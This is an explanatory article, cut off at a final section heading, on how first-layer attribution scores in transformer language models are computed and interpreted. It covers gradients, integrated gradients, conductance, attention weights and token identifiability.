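# Early-layer attribution scores as measures of token importance in transformer language models

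## What is an attribution score at the first layer?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An attribution score is a number that a researcher assigns to each input token to express how much that token influenced a chosen output, often the model's preference for one next token. First-layer scores are taken at the start of the network, before most of the model's computation.

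People most often want such scores for debugging. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the model made the verb agree with the wrong noun. Auditors also use scores to look for bias or tampering. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) traced a small model's description of someone as "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the alternative "conservative" to "the South". *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses token scores to defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants in a model.

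Scores can also help shorten prompts. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) pruned the less important parts of the documents supplied with a question and got better answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Their scores used attention from every layer, so the result supports pruning in general but doesn't show whether early scores would be enough. Early scores would take less computation. Measuring a token's effect by deleting it requires running the model again for each deletion, whereas a score that needs only the first layer is ready before the rest of the network has run.

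### One sentence through a decoder

A language model might continue the text "The river bank was" with "muddy" or "steep". Most models that generate text are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in suitable notation.

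Suppose the text splits into four tokens, one per word. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a row of numbers in a table with one row per vocabulary item. We write $x_3^0$ for the row for "bank", the third token. The model looks up the same row for "bank" whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

The model also needs information about word order. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) compared models that encode position in two different ways. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo add a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Phi-2 and Llama-3 use rotary encoding, which does not change the embedding and instead rotates vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. So the vector that enters the first block represents both the word "bank" and its place as the third word in GPT-2, but only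 the word itself in Llama-3.

The model then applies a series of blocks, 96 in GPT-3. Each block has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, and each step adds its result to a running vector at every position, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that this vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

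Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and in the first block each head $h$ adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j^0\, W_{OV}^{h}.$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}^{h}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$. The head computes them by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at positions up to $i$. The learned matrix $W_{OV}^{h}$ determines what the head copies across. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, the position of "bank" can receive something from "river" and nothing from "was". The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, by multiplying with one matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying with another. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the hidden state of "bank" after the first block is

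$$x_3^1 = x_3^0 + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(feed-forward output)}.$$

Later blocks do the same with their own weights. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, "was", by an unembedding matrix to get one number, a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Any effect of "bank" on the prediction must therefore reach the position of "was" through attention, in the first block or a later one.

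Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no blocks at all. It maps the present token's embedding directly to the logits, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Without blocks, the model in the example would predict from "was" alone, and "river" and "bank" would have no effect.

### Three places with one name

In papers, "first layer" can mean the embeddings, the hidden states after the first block, or the attention weights inside that block, and an attribution score means something different for each.

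A score at the embeddings belongs fairly clearly to a token, because the vector contains only the token and perhaps its position. Liu and colleagues take their scores at this point. After the first block, the vector at "bank" may contain something copied from "river", so a score there belongs more to a position than to a word. Rahimi and colleagues score the hidden states of every layer with a method called layer conductance, and they are careful to describe each score as the importance of the "spatial slot" that the token occupies.

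Attention weights are further removed from a token score. Each head has one weight for every pair of positions, so getting one number per token requires a rule for combining them. As Ferrando and colleagues note, the weight also leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. A large weight on a short vector has very little effect. Some tokens, usually the first, get a lot of attention regardless of their content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that simple averages of attention weights over heads have proved unreliable as attributions, and their own method uses deletions to learn how much each head should count.

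Numbering makes the confusion worse. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) number both vectors and blocks from zero, so their layer 0 takes the embeddings as input. Ferrando and colleagues call the same block layer 1. *Model outputs*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library, describes a list of hidden states with one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer, and a list of attention weights with one entry for each layer. Index 0 therefore refers to the embeddings, before the first block, in the first list and to the attention weights inside that block in the second.

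| Place | Suzuki and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | vectors at 0 | vectors at 0 | hidden states, index 0 |
| Attention in the first block | layer 0 | layer 1 | attentions, index 0 |
| Hidden states after the first block | vectors at 1 | vectors at 1 | hidden states, index 1 |

An error of one is usually harmless in a deep network. Here it decides whether the vector contains any context at all.

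### What "important" can mean

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) lists "important", "responsible" and "influential" as words people use for what these scores convey, and notes that the methods measure different things. Attribution scores have at least four meanings.

The output is *sensitive* to a token if a slight change to the token's vector would change the output a lot. A token *contributes* to the output if part of the result is due to the token as it stands. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes the two and uses "saliency" only for the second. For example, suppose the output is $3a + 0.1b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 50$. The output is 30 times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but $a$ contributes nothing and $b$ contributes the whole value of 5.

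The other two meanings concern the presence or absence of whole tokens. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) defines a feature as *necessary* if removing it changes the model's decision, and as *sufficient* if introducing it does. In language, a token can easily have one property without the other. In "The muddy river bank was", both "muddy" and "river" suggest the landscape sense of "bank". Deleting either one may hardly change the prediction, so neither is necessary, though each might be sufficient without the other. In "not bad", both words are necessary for a favourable reading, but neither is sufficient alone.

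Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as necessity, so a set of tokens influences the model if removing the set would substantially affect what the model generates. They regard a gradient, the output's rate of change with respect to a token's vector, as an approximation to that effect. The approximation may be poor, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the vector and deletion is a large change. Deletion can also mislead when tokens are removed one at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual inference that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. With "muddy" and "river", this inference could lead to the conclusion that neither word has any influence, although together they settle the meaning.

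All four meanings also depend on which output is chosen, because a token can matter for one output and hardly at all for another. Liu and colleagues offer separate scores for the logit of one target word, the whole distribution over next tokens, and the model's confidence.

### Token identity and contextual meaning

Much of the argument over first-layer scores is about whether they reflect which word is present or what the word means in context. Both possibilities need definitions that an experiment could test.

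Token identity is the vocabulary item at a position, regardless of the surrounding sentence. A vector carries identity to the extent that we can work out the item from it. A score follows identity to the extent that it stays the same when the same token appears in different sentences.

Contextual meaning is what a token contributes because of the tokens around it. For example, "bank" has different senses in "The river bank was" and "The savings bank was". If "river" and "savings" are single tokens, "bank" is in third place both times, so its embedding is the same and any later difference at its position must come from the second word. The vectors at "bank" can differ after the first block, but that alone is weak evidence about meaning, because attention may simply have copied information about the neighbouring word. The test needs a control that changes the neighbour but keeps the sense,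 such as "The merchant bank was". If replacing "savings" with "river" shifts the vector at "bank" more than replacing it with "merchant" does, and the same pattern holds over many words and sentences, then the vector reflects the word's sense as well as its neighbour.

Scores need more careful interpretation than vectors. "Bank" could be equally important to the prediction in both senses, in which case an accurate score would not change. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a method ignores meaning. The evidence is stronger only if an independent measurement, such as deletion, shows that the token's effect did change.

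### Early-only scores and whole-network scores

Scores taken at the same place can rest on very different amounts of computation. An early-only score uses only what the model has computed by the end of the first block, such as the length of a token's embedding or a first-block attention weight. It can still depend on context. The attention weight from "was" to "bank" can vary between sentences because the weights must sum to one, and "river" and "savings" take different shares. But the weight depends only on which tokens are present and in what order, and later blocks can't change it.

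A whole-network score is a derivative of the final output, taken with respect to an early vector. Write $f$ for the chosen logit, $L$ for the number of blocks and $X^l$ for the hidden states at all positions after block $l$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i^0} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X^L}\cdot\frac{\partial X^L}{\partial X^{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial X^1}{\partial x_i^0}.$$

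The derivative includes a factor for every block, evaluated at the hidden states that this particular sentence produced. Because the blocks are nonlinear, the gradient at the embeddings depends on context, even though the embeddings themselves contain none. For example, the derivative for "bank" can change when "river" becomes "savings". If the blocks were linear, the factors would be constants and the derivative would be the same for every sentence.

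Replacing the weights of every block after the first with random numbers would distinguish the two kinds of score, because it would generally change a whole-network score but leave an early-only score unchanged. Bau Lab teaches a similar check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018: randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, as it should if it reflects what the model learned. An early-only score always fails this check if only the later blocks are randomised. It might still predict importance fairly well if later blocks tend to use the tokens that stand out early, but researchers would need to establish that by experiment.

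A gradient-based score can be of either kind. Suzuki and colleagues apply a gradient method across a single block to measure how much the vector at one position contributes to the vector at another position one layer up. At the first block this gives an early-only score, because the derivative covers only that block. Rahimi and colleagues compute conductance scores starting from the next-token logit, so the score for a hidden state after the first block depends on the whole network.

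In a decoder, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state contains no information about later words at any layer. In "The bank of the river was", nothing computed from the hidden state at "bank" alone can distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, because "river" comes later. The hidden state at "was" can draw on both words, so the derivative of the prediction made there with respect to the embedding of "bank" can depend on "river". How much it does in practice varies with the model and the sentence.

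## How are these scores calculated, and what does each one measure?

Most first-layer scores start from the same calculation. A researcher chooses an output $f$, such as the logit of "muddy", runs the model on the prompt, and uses backpropagation to find the derivative of $f$ with respect to the embedding $x_t$ of each token $t$. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for every token. Each token's derivative, $\nabla_{x_t} f$, is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, often thousands. Gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients turn such vectors into one number in different ways. Layer conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden states, and first-block attention weights need no derivatives.

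### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

$$\|\nabla_{x_t} f\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,k}}\right)^2}.$$

It measures sensitivity, and because a length is never negative, it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output.

Liu and colleagues use a more general version in their Jacobian Scopes. Let $y$ be the hidden state at the last position after the final block and the final normalisation, so that multiplying $y$ by the unembedding matrix $W$ gives the logits. The Jacobian $J_t=\partial y/\partial x_t$ is a square matrix that contains the response of every entry of $y$ to every entry of $x_t$. Filling in the whole matrix would take one backward pass for each entry of $y$. Liu and colleagues instead choose a single direction $v$ and compute

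$$\text{Influence}_t=\|v^{\mathsf T}J_t\|_2 .$$

With $v$ held fixed, this is the gradient norm of one number, $v^{\mathsf T}y$, so it needs only one backward pass.

If the embedding moves by a small vector $\delta$, then $y$ moves by about $J_t\delta$, and its movement along $v$ is about $v^{\mathsf T}J_t\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this last quantity is at most $\varepsilon\|v^{\mathsf T}J_t\|_2$ for a shift of length $\varepsilon$, and a shift in the direction of $J_t^{\mathsf T}v$ reaches that maximum. Influence therefore measures the largest first-order change along $v$ that a small shift of a given size could cause. The direction that causes the largest change may not lead towards the embedding of any real word.

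The choice of $v$ determines which output the score explains. Semantic Scope sets $v$ to a target word's row of $W$, so $v^{\mathsf T}y$ is that word's logit and the score is the norm of the logit's gradient. A logit can rise without making its word more likely, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A token that raises all the logits equally could therefore get a high score but have no effect on the prediction.

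Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution $p$ over next tokens. When $y$ shifts by a small $\delta y$, the resulting change in $p$, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about $\tfrac12\,\delta y^{\mathsf T}F\,\delta y$, where

$$F=W^{\mathsf T}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T}\right)W$$

is the Fisher information matrix. Liu and colleagues set $v$ to the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which a small shift changes the distribution most. They tested how much one direction leaves out on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which predicting the last word requires the whole passage. In LLaMA-3.2 1B the top direction accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues on average, and the top ten for about 65%.

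Temperature Scope sets $v$ to $\hat y=y/\|y\|_2$, the direction of the final hidden state, so the score is the gradient norm of $\|y\|_2$. The logits equal $\|y\|_2$ times $W\hat y$, so for a given direction a longer $y$ spreads the logits apart and makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for forecasting numbers, where the predicted distribution is roughly bell-shaped and its variance is inversely proportional to $\|y\|_2$. However, $\|y\|_2$ is only a partial measure of confidence, because the direction of $y$ also affects how sharp the distribution is. In Llama models, the final normalisation also brings every hidden state to the same length and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so $\|y\|_2$ can vary only because the gains differ, and every token would score zero if they were all equal.

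All of these scores take little compute. For a short translation prompt on one NVIDIA RTX A4000, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, with derivatives for the model's weights switched off.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

$$x_t\cdot\nabla_{x_t}f=\sum_k x_{t,k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,k}}.$$

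Gradient-times-input adapts a method used for linear models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners debug a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature, and that in a deep network the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. The product is also a first-order estimate of how much $f$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, so it is the natural gradient counterpart of deletion. It requires the same single backward pass as the gradient norm but, unlike the norm, has a sign.

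Published scores with this name are not always comparable. Ferrando and colleagues describe the dot product above, whereas Liu and colleagues multiply the same two vectors entry by entry and take the length of the result. For a two-entry embedding with products 3 and −3, the dot product is 0 because the effects cancel, but the length is about 4.2 because both effects increase the token's score.

In a linear model with no constant term, the dot products for all the tokens add up to the output. This property, called conservation, lets a reader treat the scores as shares of a total. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) reports that two components of the transformer architecture break conservation significantly, so the scores can add up to much more or much less than the output.

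### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how the output changes near one input, and the output may be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x=1$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient norm and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the function's only input. Something similar can happen when a model already gives the next word a probability close to 1, which can hardly rise further.

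Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from a neutral baseline input $X'$ to the real input $X$. The score of token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=(x_t-x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_t}f\big(X'+\alpha(X-X')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

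In practice, computers approximate the integral. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the usual procedure for text, which places $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line between baseline and input, computes the gradient at each point, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by $x_t-x'_t$ entry by entry and sums over the entries to get one score per word. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient computations at 20 to 300. Liu and colleagues used 100 points and estimated that the method took about 100 times as much computation as Semantic Scope.

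The main advantage is completeness, which means that the scores of all tokens add up to $f(X)-f(X')$. This provides a check on the calculation, because a sum far from this difference means that the path has too few points. Completeness holds when each token's score is the signed sum of the entries in its vector. Liu and colleagues again use the vector's length instead, and these lengths need not add up to $f(X)-f(X')$.

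### The example of "not good"

A tiny model shows how the scores come apart. Let $g$ be 1 if the word "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, let $n$ do the same for "not", and let the model rate how favourable a text is by

$$f=g(1-2n).$$

"Good" alone gets a rating of 1, "not good" gets −1, and an empty text gets 0. Each word's embedding is a single number that doesn't depend on the other word.

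The derivatives are $\partial f/\partial g=1-2n$ and $\partial f/\partial n=-2g$. For "not good", where both inputs are 1, they equal −1 and −2, and multiplying by the inputs leaves them unchanged. Deletion gives the same figures. Without "good" the rating would be 0, so the presence of "good" makes a difference of $-1-0=-1$. Without "not" the rating would be 1, so "not" makes a difference of $-1-1=-2$. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path, which gives

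$$\mathrm{IG}_{g}=\int_0^1(1-2\alpha)\,d\alpha=0,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_{n}=\int_0^1(-2\alpha)\,d\alpha=-1 .$$

| Score for "not good" | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Deletion of one word | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Gradient times input gives "good" a score of 1 in the text "good" and −1 when "not" is added, even though $g$ equals 1 in both texts. The score changes because, although the vector for "good" contains no context, the derivative with respect to it depends on $n$. The derivative for "bank" can depend on "river" in the same way.

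The gradient norm of "good" is 1 with or without "not", because the negation changes only the sign of the derivative. If "not" halved the rating instead of reversing it, so that $f=g(1-\tfrac12 n)$, adding "not" would lower the gradient norm of "good" from 1 to 0.5. So a gradient norm can depend on context and still stay the same when another word reverses the meaning.

Gradient times input matches deletion exactly here because $f$ is a straight-line function of each word when the other is fixed. Under either method, the two words' scores add up to −3, although the rating is only −1. The rating is $g-2gn$, and the second term needs both words. Deleting either word removes that whole term, so each word's score includes the full −2. Integrated gradients splits the −2 equally between the words. "Good" gets 1 for its own effect and −1 for its half of the shared term, for a total of 0. Deleting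 "good" would still change the rating, so its score of 0 does not mean that it is irrelevant.

How to divide the shared term is partly a matter of convention. If the path introduced "good" first, the scores would be 1 for "good" and −2 for "not". In the opposite order, they would be −1 for "good" and 0 for "not". All of these divisions satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods based on a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. They also acknowledge that the choice can be subjective if methods may average over several paths. For example, suppose the function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, whereas averaging over the two orders gives each input half.

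### Baselines and rescaled embeddings

The baseline represents a missing token. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding for text and recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. This works best for a classifier's probability. A logit has no natural zero, so a model that receives only zero vectors still gives "muddy" some arbitrary logit. The scores then divide up the difference between the actual logit and that one.

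*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four ways to fill the baseline for RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions: zeros, the embedding of the mask token (which hides words during training), the embedding of the padding token, and the mean of all the input embeddings. All four baselines keep the text's start, boundary and padding tokens unchanged, so those tokens get a score of zero.

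Any token that matches its baseline gets a score of zero, because the factor $x_t-x'_t$ is zero. Suzuki and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured what each position contributes to one output position within a single block. One of their baselines is the vector at the output position, which forces that position's contribution to itself to be zero. They replace this score with the value from a zero baseline, multiplied by the ratio of the two methods' totals over all the other positions. In the first block, the score for how much a token contributes to its own next hidden state therefore depends partly on this replacement method.

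A zero baseline has another difficulty in language models. Modern transformers rescale each vector just before the attention step and again before the feed-forward network. Llama models divide the vector by the root mean square $s$ of its entries and then apply learned gains. Leaving out the gains, an embedding that has shrunk to a fraction $\alpha$ of its size becomes

$$\operatorname{norm}(\alpha x)=\frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2s^2+\epsilon}},$$

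where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As long as $\alpha s$ is well above $\sqrt\epsilon$, the factor $\alpha$ cancels, and the first attention step receives almost the same vectors as it would from the full-size sentence.

With $s=0.1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, for example, the rescaled vector has about 30% of its full length at $\alpha=0.01$ and about 95% at $\alpha=0.1$. Almost all of the change in what the first attention step receives, from a blank input to the real one, therefore happens in the first tenth of the path. With 20 evenly spaced points, the first gradient would be taken at $\alpha=0.05$, where the vector has already reached about 85% of its length, so the sum could miss most of the total it is meant to approximate.

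Liu and colleagues' results in LLaMA-3.2 are consistent with this. The gradients along the path were largest near the zero end, where they decreased roughly exponentially from the first token onward. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. As a result, early tokens outweighed "Columbia" in the sentence about a liberal or conservative person. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, which dominate when the input is far from anything in the training data. Rescaling may explain why the gradients near zero are so large, and attention sinks may explain why they are concentrated on the first tokens. In their deletion tests, integrated gradients usually did worse than Jacobian Scopes, which require less computation.

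Points along the straight line are not embeddings of real words. One possible remedy, used in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, is to build a path that passes close to actual words. The *sociopsychological semantic markers* paper notes that this keeps completeness but requires a computationally intensive search for nearby words.

Rescaling also affects gradient times input, which needs no baseline. The dot product $x_t\cdot\nabla_{x_t}f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as the embedding is scaled up. But scaling an embedding has almost no effect on the first attention step in a Llama model. The score for "bank" therefore reflects very little of the information that first-block attention copies from "bank" to "was". Most of the score comes from the embedding's presence in the residual stream at the position of "bank", where scaling it up makes it larger relative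 to what the blocks add.

The gradient norm doesn't have this problem, because changing an embedding's direction still changes the rescaled vector. But a token can get a higher gradient norm because its embedding is short, and an embedding's length depends only on which token it is. If an embedding is half as long, a shift of a given size turns it about twice as far, so the part of the gradient that passes through the rescaling step doubles. Multiplying the gradient norm by the embedding's length would reduce this bias.

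In GPT-2, scaling only the word embedding up from zero leaves the position vector unchanged, so the input changes gradually from the position vector alone to the position vector plus the word embedding. Using a "zero baseline" therefore also requires choosing whether to set the position vector to zero.

### Layer conductance

Integrated gradients gives credit to inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to the inside of a network by splitting the gradient with the chain rule. For a hidden unit $u$, meaning one number inside the model, the conductance from token $t$ is

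$$\mathrm{Cond}_t^{u}=(x_t-x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha ,$$

with the derivatives taken along the same path from baseline to input. It measures how much of the token's integrated gradient passes through $u$. Summing over all tokens gives the total conductance of the unit.

The original formula was awkward to compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add gradient operators to the TensorFlow library, and they limited one experiment to 100 images because the calculation scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 the hidden unit traces its own path, and by the chain rule its total conductance is

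$$\mathrm{Cond}^{u}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{du}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\Big|_{k}\,(u_k-u_{k-1}),$$

where $u_k$ is the value of the unit at the $k$-th point. At each point, one multiplies the gradient at the unit by the unit's latest change, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of points, as it does for integrated gradients.

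Shrikumar and colleagues found that using more points did not help in a small test on an image classifier. They compared the predicted and actual effects of resetting the 10% of units in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 457.9 with 10 points, 458.5 with 100, and 457.3 when they multiplied a single gradient by each unit's difference from its baseline. They caution against generalising from this, because a single gradient fails wherever the output has plateaued.

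To score positions in a language model, one has to decide which conductances to add together, and the two versions of the paper by Rahimi and colleagues do this differently. The first version keeps the input token $t$ fixed and sums over all the units $N_l$ in layer $l$:

$$C_l^{\text{first}}(t)=(x_t-x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1\sum_{u\in N_l}\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha .$$

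Suppose that $N_l$ contains every entry of the hidden states at every position after block $l$. Everything that reaches the output must then pass through these units, since later blocks receive nothing else. By the chain rule, the sum inside the integral is exactly $\nabla_{x_t}f$, so

$$C_l^{\text{first}}(t)=\mathrm{IG}_t\quad\text{for every layer } l .$$

The formula no longer depends on the layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the same identity for networks in general. For a fixed input, summing the gradient flow through all the units of a layer gives the input's integrated gradient. The identity requires $N_l$ to include the complete hidden states. If it contained only the feed-forward units, the residual stream would carry information past them and the scores could differ from layer to layer.

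The revised version gives credit to a hidden state instead of an input token. It sums over the entries of $x_t^l$, the hidden state at position $t$ after block $l$, and includes contributions from all input tokens:

$$C_l^{\text{revised}}(t)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t^l}\cdot\frac{dx_t^l}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The two definitions agree at the embeddings, because $x_t^0$ moves in a straight line and its rate of change is $x_t-x'_t$. They can differ after the first block. Suppose a single block does all the computation for "not good". After it, the position of "not" still contains $n$, the position of "good" contains $g(1-2n)$, and the model computes its rating from the position of "good". The first definition gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, as at the embeddings. The revised definition gives the position of "not" 0, because the output no longer depends on it, and the position of "good"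 −1. This second score reflects both words, because the block has moved the information about "not" to the position of "good".

In the last layer, the revised definition always assigns all the credit to the last position. The model computes the next-token logit from the hidden state at that position, so $\partial f/\partial x_t^L$ is zero everywhere else, however much the earlier words mattered. Rahimi and colleagues report this pattern as the end point of a growing preference for recent positions, but at the final layer it follows from the definition. Their profiles also differ between layers, which the first formula would not allow for complete hidden states, so the results fit the revised definition better.

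The first version then divides each score by the sum of the scores over all tokens. By completeness, that sum is $f(X)-f(X')$, which may be negative or close to zero. For "not good" the sum is −1, so "not" gets a normalised score of 1 and appears to have raised a rating that it lowered. When the output is nearly the same for the sentence and the baseline, the division can turn small scores into very large ones.

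Like integrated gradients, conductance doesn't necessarily match the effect of removing one thing at a time. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed individual filters, which are groups of units, from an image classifier and compared the drop in the output with several scores. Conductance correlated with the drop at 0.79, while gradient times activation, the hidden-unit version of gradient times input, correlated at 0.92. They consider the test biased towards gradient times activation because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient in one large step. "Not good" is an extreme case, where single deletions match gradient times input exactly but don't match integrated gradients.

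### Attention weights in the first block

First-block attention weights are the cheapest of these scores. In head $h$, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij}^{h}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}^{h}\,x_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $W_{QK}^h$ is a learned matrix that compares pairs of vectors, $d_h$ is the dimension of the head, and the $x$ are embeddings after rescaling. The formula leaves out rotary encoding. The calculation needs no backward pass and nothing beyond the attention step of the first block. It measures the share that position $j$ has in what one head adds to position $i$.

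Attention weights can be read literally as attention between words only in the first block, where the model has not yet mixed the vectors. In block ten, a large weight from "was" to "bank" could be passing on information about "river" that earlier blocks mixed into the vector at "bank". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticise a long list of studies for treating such weights as attention between words.

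Even when we correctly identify where the attention goes, the attention weight doesn't measure importance because it leaves out the length of the vector $x_jW_{OV}^h$. If "the" has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1, while "river" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20, then "the" adds a vector of length 0.9 and "river" adds one of length 2. Ferrando and colleagues describe two corrections. One scores each token by the length of its weighted vector, and the other by how close that vector is to the head's whole output. Both better capture what the head adds, but neither shows whether later blocks use it.

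Quite different weights can produce the same output, a deeper problem that Brunner and colleagues call non-identifiability. Suppose the values in a head are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 produce an output of 1, and so do the weights 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The middle token looks dominant in the first case and negligible in the second, but the head's output is the same, so the difference in weights can't affect anything after the head.

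A change in the attention weights leaves a head's output the same if the changes, multiplied by the tokens' value vectors, sum to zero in each of the head's $d_h$ dimensions. The new weights still sum to one if the changes themselves sum to zero. This gives $d_h+1$ equations, with one unknown per token. If there are more tokens than equations, some nonzero change satisfies them all, and a small enough version of it keeps every weight positive. In BERT, which reads in both directions, $d_h$ is 64. In a decoder, only tokens up to the attending position count, so the output may uniquely determine the weights at early positions in a prompt even when it doesn't at later ones.

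The model still computes one particular set of weights, and the alternatives are hypothetical. But the proof shows that a token's effect can't be read directly from its weight, because part of the weight may cancel in the output. Brunner and colleagues therefore define "effective attention", which subtracts that part. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for sequences shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts got longer. With effective attention, a peak in the middle layers on the token that separates sentences disappeared. Effective attention is harder to interpret in one respect, because some of its values can be negative and they no longer form shares of a whole.

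In the first block of a Llama model, even a short prompt can have this problem. Rotary encoding affects how the head compares positions but not the value vectors it copies, so two occurrences of "the" have identical value vectors. Shifting weight from one occurrence to the other doesn't change the head's output, though changing their combined weight can. In GPT-2, the added position vectors generally make the two value vectors different, which removes this particular ambiguity.

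## How much of a token's identity survives the first block?

A score for a hidden state after the first block belongs to a position, but readers usually see it printed over the word at that position. This label makes sense only if the hidden state at "bank" still represents "bank". Much of the earlier work assumed that it does. Brunner and colleagues tested the assumption, and their results are the usual starting point.

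### The nearest-neighbour test

The experiment used BERT-base, which has 12 blocks and hidden states of 768 numbers. It covered 21,723 tokens of text from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of sentence pairs whose development set has 408 examples.

The test compares the hidden state at one position with the input vectors of all the tokens in the same text. It succeeds if the closest input vector is the one at the same position. Brunner and colleagues call the percentage of successes the token identifiability rate. With 58 tokens in an average example, guessing would succeed about 1.7% of the time.

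Researchers first compared the hidden states with the input vectors directly. This untrained lookup worked well up to about layer 4, then became steadily less accurate. A hidden state could still contain the token's identity in a changed form, so they also trained a linear map for each layer to turn hidden states back into input vectors. The training and test sets shared no sentences. With the map, the lookup recovered 93% of tokens even at the last layer.

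Comparing vectors by angle worked better than comparing them by distance, which suggests that BERT encodes identity mainly in a vector's direction. How it encodes identity also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at that layer and did even better on most earlier layers.

The test is easier than it may seem. The map has to pick out one token from a few dozen, not from BERT's full vocabulary of about 30,000. The input vectors also include position vectors, so a hidden state that contained only its position could pass without any information about the word. If a text contains "the" twice, the two input vectors differ only in position.

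Brunner and colleagues answer the second concern by citing evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, while tokens remain identifiable. That is a good reply for the deeper layers, but it doesn't help with the first block, where the positional information is still present. Identifying a token there is therefore weaker evidence that the word itself has survived.

### A token's share of its own hidden state

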